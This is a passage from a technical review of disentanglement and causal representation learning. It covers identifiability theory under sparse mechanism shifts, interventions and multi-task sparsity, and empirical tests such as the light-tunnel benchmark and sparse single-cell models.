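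Softplus networks score slightly lower after a linear map than after a rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map can't score lower than the best rotation, and the search must sometimes fail to find it. A low score may therefore mean either that the parts overlap or that the search failed. The method is also biased towards higher scores for more flexible maps, because the researchers started the linear search from the result of the rotation search and kept whichever saved version did best on a rough estimate of the index. They calculated the final scores on new trials, though.

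### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues tried to separate content (what a picture shows) from style (its texture, palette and artistic manner) in pretrained vision models. They redrew each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, then trained the map to place pictures close together in one block if they shared content and in the other if they shared style. The test pictures were made from new photographs and paintings.

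In Swin-Base, a widely used vision model, blocks made of whole neurons barely separated style from content. A picture's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style only 1.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. The ratio rose to 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0 with whole neurons, 2.6 after a rotation and 5.3 after a linear map. Most other kinds of vision model followed the same pattern, except the ResNet family, where even linear maps left both ratios between about 1.1 and 1.3.

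The language experiment separated meaning from grammar in three models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Each test sentence had paraphrases and also sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. The score is the fraction by which the right block outperforms the wrong one at finding the matching sentence. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the scores for grammar and meaning were both zero when the blocks consisted of whole neurons. They were 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning after a rotation, and 0.95 and 0.79 after a linear map.

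The blocks also matched brain recordings that were not used in the search. The style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, while the content block better predicted activity in higher areas, which respond more to objects. This makes the split less likely to be an accident of the method.

However, the vision and language experiments tested only retrieval. None of them removed the style block to test whether the model could still recognise objects, so the results show where information lies but not which parts the model depends on. The motion and colour networks show that these can differ.

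### Whether a flexible search can manufacture separation

If a researcher tries enough ways of dividing up a network, one of them may look modular by chance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) formalized this worry in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied a common test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. In this test, a researcher chooses a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, overwrites one variable with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

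"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. Its experiments found matches even in networks that could not solve the task. When the task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, flexible nonlinear maps got perfect scores on language models with random, untrained weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had been trained.

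Restricting the search to linear maps, as Saha and colleagues do, is therefore an important safeguard. It may not be enough, and they also ran several other controls.

For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the learned map but in different directions. The average index was 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.26 for the learned maps.

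Repeating the search with the correct answers scrambled gave an average index of 0.01. In Swin-Base, the retrieval ratios stayed close to 1 when the content and style labels were scrambled.

Some pairs of the 11 tasks, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, share most of their computation. For these pairs the index never exceeded about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. The researchers also tried to separate the content of pictures of handwritten digits from the digit's category. This should be impossible, because anyone who knows exactly what the picture shows also knows which digit it is. The search failed, although the same procedure had separated content from style.

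These controls make it unlikely that the separation is just an artifact of the search. But they all keep the trained network and vary the map, the labels or the pair of functions. An untrained network also retains a good deal of information about its input, and a linear map might separate content from style there too. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the retrieval results how much of the separation comes from training. The experiments also did not compare different kinds of shift in the training data, so they don't show whether sparse shifts would have made the separation cleaner.

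The search also needs labels. Someone has to decide in advance to look for content and style, and supply examples that vary one while holding the other fixed. This is easy for paintings but much harder for a factor that nobody has thought of.

Some of the linear maps for the vision models also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others. With such a map, two blocks that look well separated in the new coordinates may be almost parallel in the network's own activity, and a small error in one could affect the other when an engineer converts an edit back. A rotation doesn't have this problem because it preserves lengths and angles. An engineer therefore has good reason to prefer a rotated subspace with a lower score to a slanted one with a higher score.

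## When sparse shifts determine the factors

In the two-neuron example, colour and position lay along the wrong axes, and we could find the right ones only because we knew the true factors. A learner that receives only pixels doesn't know those factors, so something in the data has to determine the right axes.

### Why independence is not enough

An old idea is to look for variables that are statistically independent of each other. Suppose that colour (z1) and position (z2) really are independent, and that each has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

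p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the centre. If we plot many pictures with colour on one axis and position on the other, we get a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation by any angle. The rotated variables (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2 are therefore just as independent as colour and position, and have the same distributions. The same is true of any number of Gaussian factors, as Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely. With n factors there are only about n²/2 different covariances, but the matrix that mixes the factors has n² entries.

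When the mixing is linear, each observed variable is a weighted sum of the factors. In that case, independence determines the factors, apart from their order, scale and sign, if none of them is Gaussian. For instance, two independent factors with uniform distributions form a square cloud, and the corners show the angle of rotation. A sum of independent variables also tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a learner can search for the least Gaussian combinations. This method is called independent component analysis (ICA), and mathematicians proved its central result in the 1950s.

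A camera, however, combines factors nonlinearly rather than as weighted sums. With a general nonlinear mixing function, independence is not enough to identify the factors, even when they are non-Gaussian, a result that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes how to construct false factors by stretching the true ones until their distribution is Gaussian, rotating them, and undoing the stretching. If colour and position are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rotation is 45 degrees, a picture with colour 0.9 and position 0.5 gets the new values 0.82 and 0.18. Moving the object to position 0.9 without changing its colour changes these values to 0.97 and 0.50. The new variables are independent and evenly spread, like the true factors, but changing one true factor changes both of them.

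*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses the Darmois construction as a counterexample. This construction starts from the measurements rather than the true factors. It replaces the first measurement with its percentile, and the second with its percentile among cases with the same first measurement. The two percentiles are always independent. Taking the measurements in the opposite order generally gives a different pair of "factors", which are also independent.

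Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For two or more independent factors z with any joint density, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. A world generated by z and a world generated by f(z) can produce identical pictures, so any method that separates the factors correctly in one world must mix them in the other.

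They concluded that a learner needs assumptions about both the model and the data. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods designed to encourage separation, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. However, the theorem doesn't rule out lucky results. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that a model may naturally converge to the true factors on data with suitable structure.

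### What two sparse shifts add

Suppose the learner observes two measurements, x1 = z1 + z2 and x2 = z1 − z2, and both factors are Gaussian as before. Within one environment x1 and x2 are independent, so a learner looking for independent variables might keep them.

We now add two environments. One raises the average of colour by 2 and changes nothing else, which moves the average of (x1, x2) by (2, 2). The other raises the average of position by 3, which moves the average of (x1, x2) by (3, −3). The table shows how far each shift moves the average of each of four variables the learner might consider.

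| Learned variable | Colour shift | Position shift |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 |
| x2 | 2 | −3 |
| x1 + x2 | 4 | 0 |
| x1 − x2 | 0 | 6 |

Any weighted sum u = a·x1 + b·x2 moves by 2(a + b) under the colour shift and by 3(a − b) under the position shift. Suppose we require each shift to move only one of two learned variables. The two shifts can't move the same variable, because the other would then need both a + b = 0 and a − b = 0, which would make it zero for every picture. So one variable must stay still under the position shift, which requires a = b and makes it a multiple of x1 + x2 = 2·z1. The other must stay still under the colour shift, which requires a = −b and makes it a multiple of x1 − x2 = 2·z2.

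These are colour and position, up to scale. Recovering them required knowing only that each environment changed one factor, not which factor or by how much.

### When dense shifts pass for sparse ones

With two shifts, the learner cannot check that assumption. Suppose one environment raises both colour and position by 1, and the other raises colour by 1 and lowers position by 1. Both shifts are as dense as possible. But the first moves (x1, x2) by (2, 0) and the second moves it by (0, 2), so a learner that looks for sparse shifts will choose x1 and x2, which also pass the test of independence.

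More generally, when mixing is linear and only averages are considered, any d shifts of d factors can be represented as sparse, provided no shift is a linear combination of the others. If each column of a matrix D records how one shift moves the averages, this condition means that D has an inverse. Applying that inverse to the data gives d variables, and each shift moves the average of exactly one of them.

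One more shift can expose the mistake. If a third environment raises colour by 1 and position by 2, (x1, x2) moves by (3, −1), so both learned variables change. No other pair of variables would make all three shifts sparse, because each variable is unchanged by shifts along only one direction and there are now three directions. If the shifts had been sparse in the true factors, they would all have lain along the same two lines, however many environments we added. Testing for sparsity therefore requires a baseline and at least d + 1 shifted environments. For the rendered scenes determined by ten numbers, that means a baseline and at least eleven shifted environments.

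Other features of the data can sometimes help identify the factors. If the two dense shifts had moved colour and position by (1, 1) and (1, 2), the variables that make those shifts look sparse would have been correlated, and a learner that required independent variables would have rejected them. But it would also reject the true factors whenever those were correlated.

### Mechanism sparsity

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct formal treatment of sparse shifts. The mixing function can be nonlinear, and the shifts can take any form, not just changes in an average. The learner receives the pictures and an auxiliary variable, such as an environment label or a record of a robot operator's actions. It has to learn the factors and a graph with an arrow from each shift to every factor that shift affects.

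Averages no longer suffice, so the proof compares probability densities. For environment k, let

s_k(z) = ∇ log p_k(z) − ∇ log p_0(z)

where p_0 is the density of the factors in the baseline environment, and ∇ is the list of its slopes with respect to each factor. If the factors don't influence each other within an environment, entry i of s_k is zero unless the shift changed factor i. (When only the average of a Gaussian factor moves, the entry is the size of the move divided by the variance.) Now suppose that a learner has found another set of variables, ẑ, that fits the data equally well. Re-expressing a density in new variables adds a correction term, but that term depends only on the two mixing functions and is the same in every environment, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

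ŝ_k(ẑ) = Jᵀ s_k(z)

where J is the matrix of slopes of the true factors with respect to the learned variables. If J mixes many factors together, a sparse s_k will usually turn into a dense ŝ_k. Requiring the learned shifts to be sparse therefore pushes J towards a matrix that only reorders and rescales. The cancellation also explains why theorists care so much about the shared camera: a different lens in each studio would leave a different correction term in each.

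*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many proofs in this field rely on log-density ratios of this kind. Any alternative set of factors must preserve the ratios between all the observed environments, and the theorems differ mainly in how they rule out the remaining alternatives.

The theorem has five main conditions:

1. The mixing function is smooth and invertible, so each picture corresponds to only one setting of the factors. An object hidden behind another would violate this.
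2. No factor influences another at the same moment, though it may do so a moment later. Still pictures of the motorised lamp break this condition. A video might satisfy it if the lamp turned one frame after the object moved.
3. The learned model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly in every environment.
4. The shifts have "sufficient influence", meaning that each one affects its targets in enough different ways.
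5. The learned graph has no more arrows than the true one.

Lachapelle and colleagues equate a sparse graph of this kind with the SMS hypothesis. How much the learner recovers depends on which factors each shift affects. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) gives a simple form of the rule. If some shift affects factor i but not factor j, then the true factor i does not depend on the learned variable that corresponds to j. Separating all the factors requires such a shift for every pair, in both directions.

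Factors can be separated even if every shift affects more than one of them. Suppose one shift affects colour and position, another affects colour and lighting, and a third affects position and lighting. For any two of these factors, some shift affects one and not the other, so all three can be separated. With fewer shifts, the separation may be only partial. For example, in a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, where the only recorded action turns the robot's wheels, one learned variable will match the robot's position. The other two may still be arbitrary mixtures of all three positions.

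Dense shifts can have trouble meeting the fourth condition. A single shift that changes two factors gives only one vector s_k at each setting of the factors, and one vector can't span two dimensions. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that such a shift can't meet the condition in still pictures, and they offer two remedies. In data recorded over time, the same intervention can have different effects depending on where the objects were a moment before. In still pictures, the learner needs several different interventions and the information that they affect the same factors, but it doesn't need to be told which factors those are. A fixed linear effect is also too simple to meet the condition, because if each action moves two averages in a constant proportion, repeating it at greater strength adds no new direction.

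Sparse influences over time can replace sparse shifts. If every factor depends on its own past, and no two factors influence each other in both directions, the pattern of influences from one time step to the next can be enough to separate all the factors. But if the robot pushes the ball and also chases it, each influences the other, and the two may stay mixed. If no actions are recorded, the general version of the theorem requires influences that reach back more than one time step.

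### Factors that cause one another

Assuming that factors do not influence one another at the same moment rules out many ordinary scenes, including the still pictures with the motorised lamp. Several theorems from 2023 allow factors to cause one another directly, but most require a separate intervention on every factor.

In the lamp example, sparse shifts can also leave open whether the lighting factor is the lamp's direction in the room or its direction relative to the object. A faulty motor changes the distribution of either direction given the object's position. Moving the objects changes the distribution of positions but neither of those conditional distributions. Both descriptions therefore explain the shifts equally sparsely, although the relative direction mixes lighting with position. The relative direction may even look simpler, because a working motor's aiming error need not depend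 on where the object is.

A harder intervention distinguishes the lamp's direction in the room from its relative direction. If someone disconnects the motor and turns the lamp at random, the direction in the room is independent of the object's position, but the relative direction is not. An intervention is *hard* if it cuts a factor off from its causes and *soft* if it only alters how the factor responds to them. Real changes are often soft. For example, RNA interference changes the activity of a gene without removing the influence of the genes that regulate it (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*).

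Their comparison of results for soft interventions includes these three, none of which requires the learner to know the targets:

| Result | Relations between factors | Mixing function | Factors changed per environment | What may stay mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues, 2023 | Linear | Linear | One | A factor with its direct and indirect causes |
| Ahuja and colleagues, 2023 | Factors with bounded values | Polynomial | One | Nothing |
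| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, with added Gaussian noise | Any smooth, invertible function | One or several | A factor with some of its direct causes |

Buchholz and colleagues proved in 2023 that interventions on one factor at a time can determine the factors under a general nonlinear mixing function, if the factors are Gaussian and linearly related. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, by von Kügelgen and colleagues, drops the restriction to linear relations but uses pairs of hard interventions that share a target. This pairing is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because Ng and colleagues proved that knowing which single-factor interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the names of the factors.

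In their own result, the learner recovers the whole causal graph, and a factor can stay mixed only with a direct cause that also directly causes everything the factor causes. The lamp causes nothing else in the scene, so its learned description can still be mixed with position. This changes if the scene includes a wall whose brightness depends only on the lamp's direction in the room. If the learner described the lamp relative to the object, the wall's brightness would depend on both the lamp and position. That would add an arrow that the true graph lacks, so the learner can't use that description.

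This result requires the slopes and curvatures of the log-density to vary across environments in many independent ways. The number of environments needed grows with the number of factors and the links between them, and a causal chain of ten factors needs at least 48. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* had earlier recovered as much from environments that may change several factors, but only with linear relations and a linear mixing function.

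### Fewer environments through denser interventions

If each intervention changes only one factor, the number of environments has to grow at least in proportion to the number of factors, d. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) proved in *Beyond identifiability* that a number proportional to log d is enough if each intervention can change many factors at once. The learner doesn't need to know which factors each intervention targets. But the mixing function and the causal relations must both be linear, and the interventions are very strong because they fix their targets at a constant value.

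Under linear mixing, each factor contributes to the data along its own direction. Pinning a factor, or holding it constant, removes its direction, so the data in each environment vary only within the subspace spanned by the directions of the unpinned factors. The learner can isolate one factor at a time by comparing these subspaces and finding the directions that several of them share.

The targets have to satisfy nearly the same rule as in mechanism sparsity. For every two factors, one environment must pin the first but not the second, and another must pin the second but not the first. This means that if we list the environments that pin each factor, no factor's list may contain another's. By a classic theorem in combinatorics, six environments allow at most 20 factors, because there are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six, and 13 environments are enough for a thousand factors.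 The learner also needs a baseline environment, observed under two noise settings in which the noise of each factor changes by a different ratio.

In the six-environment design, though, every environment changes ten of the 20 factors, so the shifts are hardly sparse. With at most three targets per environment, we need at least 14 environments, because each factor needs at least two unless it has one to itself. With one target per environment, we need 20. Similarly, the Mechanism Shift Score's bound was best when half the mechanisms changed. A sparse shift is easy to interpret on its own but rules out fewer possibilities.

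Lee and colleagues also prove that their method works with a finite amount of data. They know of only one earlier error bound for learning causal factors in this way. That earlier bound covers interventions on single factors and shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### Pairs of pictures and sets of tasks

Environments let a learner compare distributions, but each picture shows a different scene. A pair of pictures taken before and after a change is much more informative, because everything that did not change is identical in both. In the example with x1 and x2, repainting the object moves (x1, x2) along the direction (1, 1), and moving the object changes (x1, x2) along (1, −1). If each pair differs by only one of these changes, the differences across thousands of pairs fall on two lines. If both factors usually changed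 together, in varying proportions, the differences would spread across the whole plane. Each pair is a small shift, so the learner has far more shifts than factors, and the data could then violate the sparsity condition.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) proved that such pairs can identify independent factors even through a nonlinear mixing function. The learner has to know how many factors changed, but not which ones. Brehmer and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 to factors that cause one another, using pairs from before and after hard interventions with unknown targets. The main difficulty is obtaining the pairs. Rendering software can produce the same scene twice with one change, but no doctor can observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug.

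A set of prediction tasks can play the same role as a set of shifts. Suppose the answer to one task is 2·z1 and the answer to another is 3·z2. In terms of the measurements, the answers are x1 + x2 and 1.5·x1 − 1.5·x2, so a linear predictor needs two weights for each task. If the learned variables are colour and position, it needs only one weight for each. A learner that has to solve both tasks with as few weights as possible will therefore recover the factors.

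*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle et al., 2023) proves a general version in which all tasks share one representation and each adds its own sparse linear predictor. As before, for any two factors, some task must use the first without the second, and some task must do the reverse. The weights must also vary enough among tasks that use the same factors, or the learner could treat the tasks' answers as the factors, just as it could treat dense shifts as sparse ones. A related method from Fumero et al. (2023) encourages each task to use few features and different tasks to reuse the same ones.

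This may be the more realistic setting for neural networks, which often train on many tasks but seldom on labelled interventions. But the sparsity here comes from a penalty on the predictors. Without that penalty, training does not favor the true factors if a network can predict every answer equally well with dense weights.

### Factors that change different pixels

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) avoids relying on shifts. It defines factors by how they affect the image rather than how they are distributed. In the simplest version, two factors are independent if they never affect the same pixel. If the learned factors also affect separate sets of pixels, and no true factor can be divided further in the same way, the learned factors match the true ones up to their order and a relabelling of the values within each. The proof works even if the factors are strongly correlated,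 as long as each can still vary a little while the others stay fixed.

This version separates objects well when they don't overlap. It doesn't separate the properties of a single object, because changing an object's color affects many of the same pixels as moving it.

A weaker version lets two factors affect some of the same pixels, as long as neither factor affects all the pixels that the other does. The learned factors must also affect no more pixels in total than the true ones. This permits some shadows, reflections and partial occlusion. But it would still fail in the scene with the lamp if turning the lamp altered every pixel of the object, because those are the only pixels that colour affects. A change in lighting alters few mechanisms but many pixels, so a method that relies on pixels has trouble in a case where sparse shifts should help.

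### What the theorems require of the learner

All these results show that solutions agree if they fit the data perfectly and meet further requirements. They do not show that gradient descent will reach such a solution, and most of them assume unlimited data. Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the number of factors is known. A layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, but nobody knows how many factors underlie the model's training text.

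If the learned model fits every environment perfectly and the shifts vary enough, but nothing limits the number of arrows, their theorem guarantees only that the learned graph contains all the true arrows, possibly along with any number of extra ones. A representation that mixes all the factors together can satisfy this guarantee if every shift affects every variable. Full separation requires a learned graph as sparse as the true one, so the researchers limit the number of arrows during training. Methods of this kind recover factors well in some simulations, and sparse shift autoencoders apply a similar idea to language models.

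Ordinary training includes no such limit. Suppose a network has to predict the object's colour from x1 and x2, using data from all three environments. One network might keep x1 and x2 unchanged in one layer and compute (x1 + x2)/2 in the next. Another might hold colour and position in separate neurons and read off the colour. Both predict perfectly in every environment, and would still do so if we added a hundred more sparse shifts. If training tends to produce separate neurons, the cause must be something other than the network's predictions, such as a penalty on large weights or the path that gradient descent takes.

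## How methods built on sparse shifts perform on data

Researchers usually test methods that exploit sparse shifts on synthetic data generated to fit the methods' own assumptions. These tests are a fair check on the mathematics, but weak evidence of how the methods perform on data from real cameras or living cells.

### A light tunnel with five controls

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on a real optical device whose factors are known exactly. A lamp shines down a tunnel, through two rotating polarisers and into a camera. Polarisers are filters that pass light vibrating in one direction. The five factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarisers. Other sensors measure the light, the electric current and the angles.

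The mixing function is simpler than in most rendered scenes. Turning up an LED raises the pixel values roughly in proportion, except where the picture is overexposed. The polarisers dim the light by an amount that depends on cos²(θ1 − θ2), where θ1 and θ2 are their angles. Angles of 30 and 10 degrees therefore dim the picture as much as 70 and 50 do, and only a ring of reflections from the polarisers' frames distinguishes the two settings. A small supervised network, trained with the correct answers, still predicted the five factors with an R² of 0.976, so the images do contain the information needed to recover them.

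The real pictures are also noisy because the LEDs flicker and the camera adds noise, and the strength of both effects depends on the polarisers. For comparison, the researchers built a simulated copy of the tunnel that always produces the same picture from the same settings.

A computer chose the settings, so the researchers could make the causal relations among the factors fit each method's assumptions. The benchmark therefore tests whether the methods work with a real mixing function, but not whether real causes behave as the theorems require.

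### Three methods in the tunnel

The first method is the contrastive one that Buchholz and colleagues published with their 2023 theorem. It trains a network to distinguish pictures taken in a baseline environment from pictures taken after a shift. Gamella's team applied it to 10,000 baseline pictures and 10,000 from each of five other environments. Each of those environments shifted the average of only one control, which is nearly as sparse as a shift can be. The method's MCC was 0.891 on simulated pictures and 0.285 on real ones.

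The method also estimates the causal graph. Even when given the correct number of arrows, it got nearly four wrong on average with real pictures, compared with one in each simulated run. The five runs on real pictures produced very different graphs. Across 54 combinations of training settings, the best average score was only 0.36.

They attribute the drop to noise, which may hide the shifts the method has to detect. This is plausible, but the simulated copy also smooths away some of the reflections from the polarisers' frames, so noise isn't the only difference. Adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures would better isolate its effect.

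CITRIS learns from more information: a sequence of pictures and a record of which factor, if any, the experimenters changed at each step. Its theory also allows for noisy observations, but the method still failed on both real and simulated pictures.

CITRIS assigns a group of learned variables to each factor. Ideally, each group would predict its own factor with an R² near 1 and the others with an R² near 0. The average R² for a group's own factor was 0.092 on real pictures and 0.120 on simulated ones. The highest R² for any other pairing averaged 0.620 on real pictures and 0.636 on simulated ones, so some of the information was present but in the wrong group. The test pictures used independently chosen settings, so correlations among the factors can't explain this.

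The multiview method, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, compares different measurements of the same scene instead of using shifts. It is designed to keep only the factors that the measurements share. Comparing the pictures with readings from light sensors that the polarisers don't affect should isolate the three colours, and comparing the pictures with readings from an angle sensor should isolate the angle it measures.

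The method recovered the colours fairly well, with an R² of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. It didn't recover the angles, even though the angle sensors measure them almost directly. The network that processed the sensor readings worked, but the one that processed the pictures did not pick up the angles. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same picture network with the correct angles as targets, its R² was 0.993, so it was capable of extracting the angles but didn't learn to do so from the multiview training.

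### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training never reaches the solution that the theorem describes. More training or a better network might fix the second problem but not the first.

The contrastive method seems to have failed because its assumptions didn't hold, since it worked when Gamella and colleagues replaced the real mixing function with the simulated one. The other two methods did about equally badly on the angles or on all five factors without any noise, so noise can't be their main problem. The researchers suspect a combination of both problems and can't rule out an unsuitable network or too little data. A simple software error is less likely, because they first reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and consulted the methods' developers where necessary.

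After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, they later corrected their paper to clarify that different settings always produce different pictures and to fix a statement about the R² score used for the multiview method. The corrected paper still concludes that none of the three methods consistently recovered the factors.

Two later studies used simulated systems instead of the tunnel. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on images that included a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refracting. A supervised network reached an average MCC of 0.99, but none of the four other methods reached 0.6. The one based on mechanism sparsity came last, with 0.256. This was a harsh test because the method assumes sparse causal graphs and these were not sparse.

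The study does show that performance depends heavily on whether a method's assumptions hold. One of the other methods relies on enough varied environments, and its MCC rose clearly when Chen and colleagues supplied them. In a separate test with human figures in different rooms, giving that method the wrong room labels reduced its performance more than giving it pictures from only one room.

Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026) had more success with a contrastive method designed for physics, described in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*. In simulations of a damped spring, the method scored an MCC of 0.895 for stiffness and damping on the selected environments, but only 0.708 on the base distribution. The 45-degree rotation in the two-neuron example also scored 0.71, so the lower score is compatible with thorough mixing of the two factors.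 The method scored above 0.93 on three simulated magnetic systems, but each had only one factor, so there was nothing to separate.

Its theorem also doesn't require sparse shifts. It drops the requirement that some environment select for one factor and not another, and instead assumes that the shifts have a specific mathematical form and differ enough from one another. The results are encouraging for learning from several environments, but they aren't evidence that sparsity was responsible.

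### A sparse mask for single cells

The best evidence that sparsity itself can help comes from biology. Experimenters can disable a gene in a cell and then count the RNA that thousands of the cell's genes produce. Each such perturbation acts as a labelled environment. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska et al., 2022) introduced sVAE+, a model that assumes each perturbation affects only a few underlying biological processes.

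The model describes each cell with a small number of latent variables, unobserved quantities that stand for the activity of these processes. A neural network turns the latent variables into expected gene counts. A sparse mask records which variables each perturbation affects. If γ_i^a is the mask's entry for perturbation a and latent variable i, then

z_i ~ Normal(μ_i^a, 1) if γ_i^a = 1

z_i ~ Normal(0, 1) if γ_i^a = 0

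A perturbation can shift a variable's average only where the mask contains a 1. Under the model's prior, each entry's probability of being 1 averages 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of perturbations. With 100 perturbations, that is about 1%, so setting an entry to 1 requires evidence from the data.

Lopez and colleagues simulated 100 perturbations, each affecting one to three of 15 latent variables, and held out 20 of the perturbations from training. The sVAE+ model reached an MCC of 0.88. iVAE, a similar model that receives the same perturbation labels but lets every perturbation shift every variable, scored 0.47. An ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and reconstructs the data without using the labels, scored about the same. An earlier version of the sparse mask, from Lachapelle's team, scored 0.72. All the models had an R² above 0.8, so the mask mainly helped separate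 the variables rather than add information.

The mask was much less accurate than the MCC might suggest. Only about half of its links were correct, and it included only about half of the true ones. Recovery depended on perturbing enough variables. MCC fell to 0.71 when the perturbations reached only seven of the 15 variables, and to 0.5 when they reached only one. This is roughly what the theorems predict, since shifts can't separate variables that they never affect.

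Nobody knows the true latent variables in real cells, so the researchers tested prediction instead. They used data on 212 perturbations of one or two genes in leukaemia cells, held out the 30 with the largest effects, and measured how improbable the held-out cells were under each model (the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better). The score was 775.3 for sVAE+, 776.3 for the ordinary VAE and 777.9 for iVAE. These gaps were larger than the variation between training runs, but were only 0.1% to 0.3% of the score. In a larger dataset, they held out one biological pathway at a time, and sVAE+ did best in most cases.

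In an earlier attempt with chemical perturbations, neither iVAE nor the earlier sparse model did better than the ordinary VAE, probably because most of the chemicals had little effect and other differences between cells were much larger. Lopez and colleagues also warn that biologists often measure cells hours or days after a perturbation. By then, feedback may have spread the effects to many processes, so a mask that links perturbations directly to processes may no longer be sparse.

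### Better prediction without better recovery

Lopez and colleagues suggest that the sparse models' better transfer to new perturbations reflects a "more causal representation". Their own simulations give a reason to doubt this. In one set, they varied the share of all possible links between perturbations and latent variables that were really present:

| Links present | MCC, iVAE | MCC, sVAE+ | Prediction score, iVAE | Prediction score, sVAE+ |
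|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.83 | 319.3 | 309.5 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 330.6 | 322.0 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 333.3 | 322.5 |

With sparse perturbations, sVAE+ recovered the true variables better than iVAE and had better (lower) prediction scores. With dense perturbations, it still predicted better but recovered the true variables no better than iVAE. A biologist therefore couldn't tell from prediction scores alone whether sVAE+ had recovered the variables better.

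The test on real cells also can't distinguish a model that learned the true variables from one that learned a rotated mixture of them. To predict a held-out perturbation, the researchers kept the neural network fixed, switched off the mask and fitted new averages for the latent variables. Because a round Gaussian cloud stays round when rotated, both models could fit the new cells equally well.

A test by Duffy and colleagues has a similar problem. Adding noise to either of the two variables learned from the damped spring made the error in reconstructing its motion about 28 times larger. This shows that both variables carry useful information, but not that they are disentangled, because adding noise to either variable in a rotated pair would also increase the error.

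Better prediction is useful, and a model that predicted new perturbations badly would be unlikely to have found the right variables. But sVAE+ may predict better only because the mask discourages it from fitting accidental patterns in the training data. Researchers would need independent measurements of real biological processes to show that it has recovered them.

### Experiments that reveal fixed factors

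An experiment can reveal a factor without changing it, as weighing an object reveals its mass. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which the factors stay fixed and each action, or experiment, depends on only some of them. This case raises the same question of which factors the available experiments can separate, although it isn't a sparse mechanism shift.

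The network has one part that encodes the observation and another that uses the action to decide how much noise to add to each neuron. A penalty encourages the network to hide with noise every neuron it doesn't need to predict that action's result. If the network finds a representation with nothing superfluous, a theorem guarantees that factors shared by several actions are separate from the rest, though the remaining factors may still be mixed together.

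One experiment tested this with four artificial factors. The first action depended on factors 1 and 2, and the second depended on factors 2, 3 and 4. As the theorem predicts, factor 2, the only one shared by both actions, got its own neuron, while factors 3 and 4 stayed mixed. Factor 1 was mostly separate, with a slight trace of factor 2. Four other kinds of VAE separated factor 2 less well, including two that received the action in a similar way, so the separation depended on the network's design as well as the data.

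In a simulated physics experiment, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues presented the network with objects of different masses and charges. One action was to collide the objects, with a result that depends only on mass. The other was to switch on an electric field, where an object's path depends on its ratio of charge to mass, so an object with charge 2 and mass 1 follows the same path as one with charge 4 and mass 2. The network used one neuron for mass and the other for this ratio. Neither neuron represented charge alone, because neither prediction required knowing charge separately from mass. Isolating charge would take a different experiment, such as measuring the electric force on an object at rest.

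The researchers then added a magnetic field that the experimenter couldn't control. Once the field was strong enough, the result of each action depended on both mass and charge, and each neuron encoded a mixture of the two.

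## Whether ordinary training separates independent factors

The methods that exploit sparse shifts all include something designed to separate the factors, such as a sparse mask. Language model developers add nothing like this. In the main phase of training, they train the network only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so any separation inside the network has to come from the data, the network's design or the way gradient descent works.

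### Five processes behind one stream of tokens

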